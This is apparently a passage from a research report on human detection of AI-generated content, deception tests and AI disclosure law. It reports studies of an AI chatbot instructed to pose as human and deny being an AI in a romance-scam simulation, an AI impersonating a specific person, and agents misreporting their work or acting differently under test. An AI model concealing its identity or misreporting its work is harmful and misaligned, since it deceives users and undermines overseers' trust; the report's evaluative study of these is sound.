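Ordinary readers can improve quickly if they find out when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages. In each pair, a person wrote one passage and GPT-4o wrote the other as a continuation of the same person's text. People who got no feedback were right 55.4% of the time (95% interval 52.0% to 58.7%), and people who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time (62.4% to 67.8%). Everyone knew that each pair contained one AI passage, so the feedback must have improved their use of the evidence rather than their estimate of how common AI was.

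Without feedback, people tended to think a human had written the more readable passage, and they did worse than chance when they were most confident. A few were consistently wrong, which suggests they noticed a real difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Judges who read someone else's conversation

Researchers call a Turing test **displaced** when the judge only reads a transcript of someone else's interrogation, much as people on a forum often read conversations they took no part in. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave students transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 test. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original interrogators. The students judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time and real people only 58% of the time. But the interrogators had come through social media,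 so the gap in accuracy may have been due to the kind of people in each group.

In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones ran a replication that drew readers and interrogators from the same student population. The gap shrank to four percentage points and was not statistically significant. They also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o. The last two columns of the table follow from the other figures.

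| Judge | AI witnesses recognised | Human witnesses recognised | Overall accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student interrogators | 60% | 71% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Student readers | 53% | 73% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o as reader | 25% | 92% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

The paper concludes that GPT-4o was less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. Its d' suggests that it separated the witnesses about as well as the student readers did, although this estimate depends heavily on the two evidence curves having equal spread, because GPT-4o leaned so strongly towards answering "human". That lean reduced its accuracy in this test, where 395 of the 616 witnesses were AIs. If two thirds of the witnesses had been human, its accuracy would have been about 70%, the highest of the three.

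Someone reading a transcript can't choose the questions, so a reader's failure to identify the AI doesn't show that a good interrogator would fail. The small gap between readers and interrogators in the replication suggests that these interrogators gained little from choosing their own questions, but more skilful questions might have revealed more.

### Thirty studies and no pooled result

Ramos's systematic review covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. Ramos did not combine their results, because the studies differed too much in materials, judges and outcomes. Accuracy ranged from 28% for 20 instructors judging translations to 100% for two poetry experts. Seventeen of the studies reported that people did no better than chance or that it was doubtful they did better, and Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably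 beat chance.

The review's intervals make that conclusion look stronger than it is. Ramos calculated them from the number of raters, ignoring how many items each rater judged. In one study, two raters judged personal statements with accuracies of 97% and 99%. With a sample size of two, the interval around that result runs from about 33% to 100%, so it includes chance. Only 8 of the review's 34 estimates had intervals entirely above 50%, but several of the others came from panels of two to eight people. Treating those estimates as evidence of chance performance mistakes a failure to find a difference for proof that there is none.

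Ramos did not record whether researchers told judges what proportion of the items was AI, so the review can't show how common this is. None of the summaries of the 30 studies mentions a stated proportion. They describe only one comparison between judges who knew that items might be AI and judges who did not, by Kober and colleagues.

A reader can't interpret a lean towards either answer without knowing what proportion of AI texts the judges had been told of or expected. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged texts of which half were AI, and were right about 59% of the time, with a slight lean towards answering "human". That lean would be a mistake for people who knew the proportion, but reasonable for people who expected less AI. Automated detectors reached 88% on the same texts, so much of the people's difficulty lay in missing evidence that the texts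 contained.

### What each design can support

The designs in this table can overlap. A researcher can add feedback to a pair test, for example.

| Design | What the judge knows | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Nothing about AI until afterwards | How often the output makes people suspect AI when nobody has mentioned it | That people would miss the AI if they were looking for it |
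| Informed, no proportion | AI may be present, but not how often | How well these judges separate AI from human items, if they see enough of both | That the same pass rate would hold among people with other expectations |
| Informed, with a proportion | The share of items that are AI | How well judges separate the items, and how far their lean is from the best one for that share | How people lean when they have to guess the share |
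| Pair | Exactly one of two items is AI | Which item seems more human, apart from any general suspicion of AI | How often people would accept the AI item on its own |
| Three-party | Exactly one of two partners is AI, and the judge can question both | Whether the AI seems more human than real people under these judges' questioning | That better questions would not expose it |
| With feedback | Whether each verdict was right | Whether people can learn to use differences in the output | How well people do without training |

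Feedback on single items can also raise accuracy by improving the criterion, which a pair test with feedback rules out.

### The minimum a study should report

A study that claims AI output is human-like should give readers at least the following:

- The exact words that told judges about AI, the actual share of AI items, and the share that judges expected. In a concealed study, the question about expectations has to wait until the end.
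- The number of AI items and human items that judges called AI, with any "not sure" answers counted separately.
- d' and the criterion, with the formulas and intervals. The intervals should allow for the same person judging many items and many people judging the same item.
- The largest d' that the researchers would call negligible, which they should choose before collecting the data.
- How the researchers recruited and selected the judges, what practice or feedback the judges had, and how much individuals differed.
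- The model, its prompt and the source of the human items, including whether the humans were trying to seem human.
- The score of at least one stronger judge on the same items, such as experienced readers, a trained detector or a current language model. A study that omits this can claim only that its own judges failed to tell the difference.

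## Evaluating whether AI can deceive people about what it is

A bank that wants to know whether fraudsters could use a chatbot against its customers needs more than a measure of how human the chatbot seems. It needs the probability that a person in a particular situation takes the AI for a human and acts on that belief. This is the product of two probabilities:

P(takes AI for human and acts) = P(takes AI for human) × P(acts | takes AI for human)

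Turing tests and detection studies estimate only how often AI passes as human, and only among people with the expectations that the study gave them. Even when AI often passes, people can rarely act on the mistake, because someone may believe that a stranger is human and still refuse to send money.

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) make a similar argument about fake callers on video and voice calls. They propose scoring the whole interaction instead of a clip. A defence succeeds only if the target doesn't do what the attacker wants, so detecting the fake after the target has sent money doesn't count. They also recommend a comparison group without the defence, since some targets would have refused anyway. An evaluation of deception needs a similar comparison group of people who know that their partner is an AI. If they comply as often as people who don't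 know, hiding that the partner is an AI had no effect on compliance.

### Matching the test to the people at risk

Someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger may wonder who sent it and why, but is unlikely to start by asking whether the sender is a machine, which is the main question for an interrogator in a Turing test. A test that tells people they may be talking to an AI can therefore understate the danger to scam targets, because people who don't expect an AI are less likely to catch one. The judge with a d' of 1, for example, caught far fewer AIs when expecting few of them.

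A concealed test would overstate the danger for people who have been warned, such as a bank employee whose employer has told staff about fake executives. Ho and colleagues describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed because the recipient asked a question the impostor could not answer. A test for people who have been warned should include the warning they received and the checks they can make, such as calling back on a known number.

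It should also include plenty of genuine calls, because vigilance can lead people to reject those too. The base rate matters here as it did for essay detectors. In an example from Ho and colleagues, 0.1% of interactions are attacks, and a defence stops 90% of them while letting 99% of legitimate interactions through. Only 8.3% of its interventions are justified. A bank could raise that percentage by checking only large transfers, if attacks are more common among them.

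### A week of messages with a human and an AI

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) came close to reproducing a scam target's expectations. They studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship over weeks of messages before steering the victim into a fraudulent investment. Their volunteers, mostly from a university community, signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. Of the 32 who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished.

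Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers told participants that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. The agent waited before replying, split long messages into short bursts, added small typing errors and restarted lapsed conversations. It had a detailed life story and instructions to deny being an AI. The human partners had similar personas and six hours of training, and both the agent and the humans followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fraudulent investment.

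Participants trusted the AI more than the human partners on a combined score from several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI also scored higher on perceived reliability and on trust specific to online conversation, but these differences were not statistically significant. The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners.

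Those percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people out of 22. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human partners' app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The requests also differed, since the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app. The AI had prepared for its request two days earlier by mentioning that it was helping a friend improve the app.

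The human partners also had less practice than professional scammers, and chatted as part of their ordinary work duties. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described it as "a very good listener". The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep people's trust for a week while posing as a human, but weaker evidence that it would outperform a professional scammer.

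The participants' expectations differed from those of real victims in two ways that could have raised compliance. The researchers had assured them that both partners were people, which probably made them less likely to think of AI than someone contacted by a stranger. They also had more reason than a scam victim to trust the request, because the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. On the other hand, a week is short for a romance scam, and Gressel and colleagues suggest that their participants knew more about technology than typical victims.

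Asking the AI what it was would not have helped. The researchers gave its instructions to three models and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. None ever admitted to being an AI. One participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, but believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

### Identifying the AI afterwards

After the trust questionnaires, Gressel and colleagues told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Of the 22 participants, 20 chose correctly, an accuracy of 91%, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.9. This result is compatible with the trust they had shown earlier because the question was different. They now knew that exactly one partner was an AI and could compare the two.

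Bayes' rule shows how a participant could answer correctly without having been suspicious before. Suppose the participant starts with a 1% expectation that a partner is an AI, and the partner's messages are ten times as likely to come from an AI as from a human. The messages raise the probability to only about 9%, which is easy to dismiss. Then the researchers announce that one of the two partners was an AI. If the other partner's messages were equally likely from either source, the odds are 10 to 1 that the first partner was the AI, or about 91%. The announcement raised the probability by changing the prior, without any new evidence from the messages.

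Gressel and colleagues favor hindsight bias as the explanation, in which people reinterpret oddities as obvious signs once they know the truth. This could make participants overestimate how suspicious they had been, but it can't explain their accuracy. If the conversations had contained no useful clues, about half of the participants would have picked the wrong partner.

The 20 correct answers therefore show that participants remembered enough to identify the AI once they knew there was one. Some participants recalled having doubts during the week, and nearly all of them had decided that the partner was human. But participants weren't asked about suspicion before they were told about the AI, so there is no reliable count of how many suspected it during the week.

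Questions asked after a conversation can also make an AI look easier to detect than it was. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, analysed video calls between 200 people and AI avatars instructed to pass as human. After the call, the researchers mentioned AI for the first time, telling participants that they had been talking to one and asking how long it had taken them to realise. Of the participants, 80.5% said less than ten seconds, and only 1% said they had never realised.

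Many probably did notice quickly. The avatars took 3.8 seconds on average to respond, and participants often mentioned unnatural movement. But the exact figure is doubtful, because everyone already knew the answer when they reported how long they had taken to work it out. One participant who said it had taken over five minutes also described signs that gave the avatar away "from the very beginning". The calls still suggest that concealment alone won't keep people from detecting an AI with visible flaws.

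### An AI that imitates a particular person

A fraudster may need the target to believe that an AI is a particular person, such as a friend or a manager. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who are you?* using a test they call the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats with two players who both claim to be the same person, someone the interrogator knows, and has up to ten minutes to decide which is the real one. When 30 people played in groups of three acquaintances, with no AI involved, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds.

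The researchers then built an AI to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, his autobiography, a personality test, a description of his writing style and 434,085 messages from his conversations. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played against it without knowing that any player was an AI.

| Players claiming to be the author | Rounds | Interrogator chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
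| AI and a human friend | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| AI and the author himself | 20 | 7 (35%) |

Neither result differs significantly from chance. The interval for the first runs from 40% to 89%, so the AI may have been much better than a friend at imitating the author, or slightly worse. Against the author himself, the interval is 18% to 57%, so friends may or may not usually be able to recognise the AI. The second comparison also gave the AI an advantage, because the author had to answer two chats at once while a separate copy of the AI handled each chat.

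The interrogators expected an impostor but had no reason to expect a machine. An AI could therefore fail to pass as the author and still pass as a human. Several friends noticed that the AI overused emojis or repeated phrases, and one thought a player was "just trying to sound like" the author. In this game, a clumsy imitation could easily be the work of a human impostor, much as PARRY's odd replies could be symptoms of paranoia.

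Wellyanto and colleagues questioned participants before revealing that an AI had taken part. They first asked participants to imagine that one or more players had been an AI and say whether this would have changed their strategy. They then asked whether participants had ever been suspicious, and six of the 20 said they had. The researchers base their claim that the AI passed as human on the other 14.

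This check is more informative than telling participants that one partner was an AI and asking which one, because it let them say they had suspected nothing. But the first question introduced the idea, so some of the six may have become suspicious only in retrospect. The answers cover the whole session and can't be assigned to particular rounds, and no comparison group played only against people. With 20 participants, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

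The game may also exaggerate how well the AI would do as a fraudster, because players had a set topic, such as how to rescue an elephant from a roof, and the rules discouraged personal questions unrelated to it. That removed the kind of check that stopped the Ferrari attempt. One friend identified the author partly because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had taken a trip together. The AI saw the same exchange but did not take up the subject.

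### The case for telling people

Informed tests have two advantages. Participants know what they are agreeing to, which avoids the problems of consent and debriefing described earlier. The tests are also easier to repeat, because the same people can judge one model after another, while concealed tests need new participants each time, since each person can be unaware only once. Repeating a test matters when models change quickly. Google, for example, has already retired the version of Gemini that imitated the author.

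An informed test also shows what an alert person could detect, which helps in choosing a defence. If alert people can recognise the AI, a warning may be enough. If they can't, a bank will need checks that don't depend on recognising it, such as a call to a known number. A concealed test can't distinguish these cases. The 46% compliance in the romance-scam study could have come from an AI that nobody could recognise, but the later identifications suggest that many participants might have recognised it if they had considered that they might be talking to an AI.

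Wellyanto and colleagues point out that judges who are looking for deception are harder to fool than people in everyday conversation. An AI that fools them will therefore probably do at least as well with people who suspect nothing, so passing an informed test is good evidence that the AI is dangerous. Failing one is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the people at risk may never look for the clues the judges found. Evaluators also need a concealed test before they declare a model safe for people who expect a human.

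### Reporting results at several priors

A single pass rate doesn't show how expectations affect the result, so an evaluator should report results for several priors. Suppose an informed test gives a d' of 1.5, and in a concealed test, 40% of people who take the AI for a human do what it asks. Assume that anyone who recognises the AI refuses, and that people choose the best cut-off for their prior. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 targets.

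| Target's prior probability of AI | AI taken for human | Targets who comply, per 1,000 | Real people taken for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 396 | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 76% | 305 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 23% | 91 | 23% |

In the last row, the AI would deceive fewer than one target in ten, but the same model would succeed about four times as often with people who expect almost no AI. A report that gave only the last row would omit this difference. The last column shows that people who expect AI half the time would also reject nearly a quarter of the real people who contact them.

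These figures are projections. People may shift their cut-off too little, or miss evidence because they never think of AI. Partial suspicion might also make people less willing to comply, even if they still believe the partner is human. The evaluator should therefore test the projections by randomly assigning people to different instructions. One group could hear nothing about AI, another could get a general warning, and a third could learn the actual share of AI partners. Each group should include some human partners.

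Ho and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers who simulate attacks report what participants knew, and that estimates of how often an intervention is justified cover a plausible range of base rates. Here, the base rate is the actual share of attacks, not the target's prior.

### When the question is whether a model is lying

An AI can also deceive people about things other than its identity, and researchers are building detectors for its lies. If lies are rare, most alarms may be false. The detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) caught more than 99% of lies only when its false alarm rate was above 10%. At those rates, about 91% of alarms would be right in a test set that is half lies, but only about 9% would be right if 1% of statements were lies. A stricter setting still caught most lies with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if it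 caught only half, about 83% of its alarms would be right when 1% of statements were lies.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI agents misreport their work under pressure, such as when a tool fails or they receive conflicting orders. Among the runs on which an AI judge reached a verdict, it found misleading reports in none by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 1.7% of those by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 24.8% of those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The base rate of misleading reports therefore depends heavily on the model, and may be lower in ordinary use than in tasks designed to elicit them.

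The researchers also trained a detector on the internal activity of another model while that model processed records of these runs. In about 98% of pairs, the detector scored the run with a false claim higher than the run without one. But with a cut-off that produced false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with false claims. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, about 28% of honest runs would set off at least one. If 2% of all runs contained a false claim, only about 4% of flagged runs would contain one, compared with 67% if half of all runs did.

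Building the test set is difficult too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, because a model that states a falsehood may be playing a role or believe what it says. They also warn that a model could behave helpfully during testing and differently in use. If a model expects a test, its results may therefore be a poor guide to how often it will lie to users.

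## What disclosure rules do to expectations

In the romance-scam experiment, participants trusted the AI for a week, and nearly all of them identified it once the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine. A disclosure rule requires someone to tell people this at the start, before they judge, so its effects depend on what they would otherwise have expected.

Disclosure rules can rely on notices, labels or general warnings. A notice in a chat window applies to one chat partner, and anyone who believes it no longer has to judge whether that partner is an AI. A label on an article or picture applies to one item, but it also affects how people should judge unlabeled items. A general warning raises the prior expectation of AI for everything, and in the experiments described earlier, such warnings made people doubt real videos about as much as fake ones.

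### What a missing label means

Suppose AI made a share *p* of the items on a website, and the site labels a share *r* of those and never labels a human item by mistake. As shares of all items, *p*(1 − *r*) are unlabelled AI items and 1 − *p* are human ones, so

P(AI | no label) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*]

A missing label multiplies the prior odds of AI authorship by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the labelling rate. The higher the rate, the more strongly a missing label counts against AI authorship. The table gives the chance that an unlabelled item was made by AI.

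| Share of AI items with a label | If AI made 10% of items | If AI made 40% | If AI made 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 67% |
| 80% | 2% | 12% | 44% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 3% | 17% |

Where AI made 40% of the items, the site would have to label 98.5% of them to bring the chance down to 1%.

A reader who assumes that every unlabelled item is human has set the prior expectation of AI to zero, as for the letter from the 1990s, so nothing odd in the text can raise suspicion. But even readers who reason correctly miss a larger share of unlabelled AI items when other AI items are labelled. If a reader has a d' of 1 and AI made 40 of a site's 100 items, the reader's best cut-off without labels lets 46% of the AI items, or about 18, pass as human. If the site labels 32 of the 40, the reader should demand much stronger evidence before judging an unlabelled item to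 be AI, and about 94% of the unlabelled AI items pass, or 7 or 8 of the 8.

The reader is still better off overall, because far fewer AI items pass and the number of human items the reader wrongly suspects falls from about 11 to less than one. But the people who ignore a labelling rule may be those with the most to hide. If five of the eight unlabelled AI items are frauds, about two of those five would have passed without the rule, but nearly all five pass with it.

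Labels can also make people more suspicious of unlabelled items, by revealing how common AI is. Suppose another reader believed that AI made only 10% of the items, then saw labels on 32 of the 100. If she knows that the site labels 80% of AI items, she can work out that AI made 40, including 8 of the 68 without labels. An unlabelled item therefore has a 12% chance of being AI, slightly higher than her original 10%. The model in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* allows for a similar effect, where warnings on some videos make viewers doubt authentic videos that have none.

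An experiment could measure which effect is stronger by showing people a feed, varying the share of AI items that are labelled, and asking how likely each unlabelled item is to be AI. Comparing ratings of labelled and unlabelled stories is not enough. *Know Your Author* (2026), for example, predicted that ratings of unlabelled short stories would fall between ratings of stories labelled as human and stories labelled as AI. But a reader who has seen no labels on other stories has no reason to infer anything from a missing one.

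### The law in December 2026

The European Union's main disclosure rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. The table summarises them from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

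| What the rule covers | Who must act | What people must be able to see | Main exceptions, apart from law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that interacts directly with people | Provider | A notice, at the latest when the interaction starts | The use of AI is obvious |
| AI-generated or altered audio, images, video and text | Provider | Nothing: the mark is for machines to read | Standard editing, or no substantial change |
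| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | A notice | None |
| Deepfakes | Deployer | A label | Special rules for artistic, satirical and fictional works |
| AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A label | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation signed on 8 July 2026, amended the Act shortly before these rules took effect. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. That deadline has passed. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives a further date of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detection work across systems. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide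 annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

In June, the Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for marking and labelling AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code says providers should apply several layers of machine-readable marks and deployers should label deepfakes and certain AI text. Companies that sign can show more easily that they comply, but others may use different methods if they can justify them.

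These rules leave a great deal of AI content without a visible label, so a missing label doesn't guarantee European readers that something was made by a human. Publishers don't have to label AI-written short stories, or AI-written newspaper reports that an editor has reviewed and takes responsibility for. The duty to label also doesn't apply to people who post AI content for personal reasons, or to deepfakes made before 2 August. If a quarter of web pages contain AI text and a tenth of those have a visible label, an unlabelled page still has a 23% chance of containing AI text.

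The notice for chat partners is stricter. According to the European Commission, it is not enough to state that "Services on this website use AI", to mention AI in the terms and conditions, or to call a chatbot an "assistant". This is sensible because a blanket statement, like a general warning, raises the expectation of AI across the whole site without identifying which replies come from a machine. A single prominent notice will usually do, but AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice are likely to need reminders. The Commission also wants notices to be proportionate, so that people don't stop noticing them ("banner blindness").

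A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. The AI in the romance-scam experiment had instructions to deny being one, so it would break this rule if a company offered it to the public. Fraudsters already break the law, so they are unlikely to follow this rule.

California has taken a narrower approach. Its bot law, Senate Bill 1001 of 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but someone who discloses the bot is not liable. Senate Bill 243 of 2025, which covers companion chatbots, does not depend on intent. As passed, it requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and a reminder at least every three hours if the operator knows the user is a minor.

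### When the use of AI is "obvious"

The EU lets a provider leave out the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are talking to an AI. In this report's terms, that person's posterior probability of AI must be close to 100%, which can come from a strong prior expectation, strong evidence in the conversation, or both.

The European Commission gives some examples that rely on prior expectations and others that rely on evidence. Professional developers who open a code-review chatbot have no reasonable expectation of meeting a human, so their prior that it is AI is already high. A robot's visible mechanical parts are strong evidence that it is a machine. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't qualify, and neither does a help-desk chatbot if customers might take its replies for a person's.

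The Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases with "almost no doubt left" but gives no figure. If that means 99% certainty, or odds of 99 to 1, a customer who thinks a shop's chat window is equally likely to connect to a person or a machine would need evidence 99 times as likely to come from a machine as from a person. A customer who already thinks a machine is 90% likely would need evidence only 11 times as likely. As people come to expect AI in customer service, providers could therefore argue that more systems are obvious, even if the systems have become harder to recognise.

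The guidelines counter this argument in two ways. They state that knowing chatbots exist doesn't mean people recognise one when they meet it, which separates the general prior from the judgement about a particular partner. They also rule out the exception where the public includes children, older people or others for whom the use of AI is less obvious. This matters because an average can hide disagreement. If 95% of users are certain a partner is an AI and 5% are certain it is human, the average belief that it is an AI is 95%, even though one user in twenty is deceived.

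The exception is also based on the assumption that the notice rule doesn't change what people infer when they see no notice. Suppose a customer thinks there is an 80% chance that a help chat uses AI, and knows that 95% of AI chats display a notice. If this chat has no notice, the customer should lower that estimate to about 17%. As compliance with the rule rises, an AI without a notice becomes less obvious. A provider who relies on the exception should therefore test whether its AI is obvious to people who are used to seeing notices, because a study from before August 2026 could overstate how obvious it is now.

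### Telling people what they already know

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 UK adults to each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. They ran the study in the last week of July, days before Article 50 took effect. The chatbot had instructions to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing that goal. Participants rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

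Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the disclosure varied. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. A third saw the same badge, but this group's card and banner also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The card named the policy and quoted the instructions.

| Disclosure | People | Average rise in support |
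|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI identity | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI identity, persuasive intent and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The label had almost no effect on persuasion. After statistical adjustment, the labeled and unlabeled groups differed by 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than their preset limit of 3.7 points in either direction. Inattention can't explain this, because 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it.

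The most likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked afterwards who they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of each group said an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. The question may have prompted a few to think of AI for the first time, but it can hardly explain why nearly everyone gave that answer. In the group without a label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one, so people's memory of a disclosure is poor evidence that a company displayed it.

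A notice can't do much when almost everyone already has the right belief. If 2% of people thought the chatbot was human, and the label halved the effect of that belief on them, the group average would fall by only about 0.13 points. The experiment could not have detected a change that small. It also doesn't show how a notice would affect people who mostly expect a human, such as the targets of a romance scam. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr restrict their conclusion to direct conversations with chatbots, and say that labels might still be useful in feeds, where readers may not otherwise know what produced an item.

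A notice may not reduce persuasion, even among people who were mistaken. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which conversations persuaded people about equally whether they thought their partner was an AI or a human, and another study in which AI labels on written arguments didn't make them less persuasive. Someone who hears a good argument for a tax may not care who made it, but someone who believes they are falling in love probably would care whether their partner is an AI.

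Disclosing the intent worked because it gave people information they lacked. They became more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more in their heads, and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. It's unclear which part of the disclosure mattered most, because the card revealed the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal together. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before and required at least two rounds of conversation, whereas people at home could close such a message.

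### The same text with a different label

Labels have a much larger effect when people judge quality. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in many styles, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote its own version in each style. They asked 556 people which of two passages matched the style better. Some people saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. Those who saw no labels, and whose task never mentioned AI, chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time.

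*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that used the same three conditions for more practical writing. Raters chose between human and AI versions of encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The table shows how often judges in both studies preferred the AI text.

| Judges and task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
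|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| People, encyclopedia introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| People, news summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| People, persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

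The difference between the last two columns is due to the labels alone, since the texts were the same. In the literary task it was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for language models. But the human label named Queneau, so people may have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the test with neutral labels, and even with "an award-winning AI", but only the language models took part in those repeats. Because of the models' bias, a company that lets a model rank submissions should hide any AI labels from it if it wants to compare quality alone.

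Zhu and colleagues also conclude that their raters could not tell the AI texts from the human ones. That conclusion is fair for the introductions and persuasive paragraphs, where the raters guessed wrong about half the time. For the summaries, they guessed wrong only 43.1% of the time, which is better than chance given about 1,800 judgments.

A 2026 experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested the effects of a short story's true author and its stated author separately. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), 1,682 people took part, and the experiment used three stories by people and three by ChatGPT. Readers found the AI stories better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed were by people, so AI stories falsely labeled as human did best. With so few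 stories, the preference for AI may partly reflect which ones were chosen, but that can't explain the effect of the label, because the researchers varied it on the same stories.

The penalty appears in many experiments. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments, with 27,491 participants, that tested how AI labels affect judgments of creative writing and whether anything could soften the effect. In a study summarised in *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, readers judged a story more harshly when they thought an AI had written it, but spent as much money and time on it as readers who thought the author was human.

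When people guess for themselves whether AI wrote something, it is harder to tell how that belief affects their judgement than when a label tells them. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people to guess whether a human or an AI had justified a moral choice, and whether they agreed with the justification. People agreed less with justifications they attributed to AI, whatever the true source. Suspecting AI may have made them disagree, or they may have attributed views they disliked to AI, especially as they seemed to expect AI to favour cost-benefit calculations. A randomly assigned label rules out the second possibility, because the researcher decides what each reader is told about the source.

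The penalty also makes labelling less reliable, because authors who expect a worse rating for disclosing AI use have a reason not to disclose it. In the earlier example, if the labelling rate fell from 80% to 50%, the chance that an unlabelled item was AI would rise from 12% to 25%. Authors who stopped labelling their work would avoid the penalty that the others still faced, and would benefit from readers' trust in unlabelled items.

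### The liar's dividend

People can also exploit suspicion of AI by dismissing genuine evidence against them, such as a real recording, as AI-made. The advantage they gain is called the **liar's dividend**.

Suppose a genuine recording shows a politician taking a bribe, and its details are ten times as likely in a real recording as in a fake. A viewer who expects 1% of such recordings to be fake should conclude that this one has a 0.1% chance of being fake. For a viewer who expects half of them to be fake, the chance is 9%, which may be enough to save the politician's career. The politician's denial should not change either estimate much, because a guilty politician would deny it too. The liar's dividend comes from the high prior, so general warnings about deepfakes can help liars by raising it. The warning above the genuine footage of Mitt Romney had this effect, even though nobody had claimed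 that the footage was fake.

AI labels offer little protection against a politician who claims that a genuine recording is fake. If the recording has no label, the politician can reasonably reply that a forger would not have added one. Someone who wants to discredit the recording could also repost it with an AI label. In the earlier example, where 40% of items are AI-made and 80% of those are labelled, if 5% of human items had false labels, about 9% of the labelled items would be human-made. A witness or the original file would be better evidence, because a forger would find those harder to supply.

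### Labels for all AI, for some AI, or for human work

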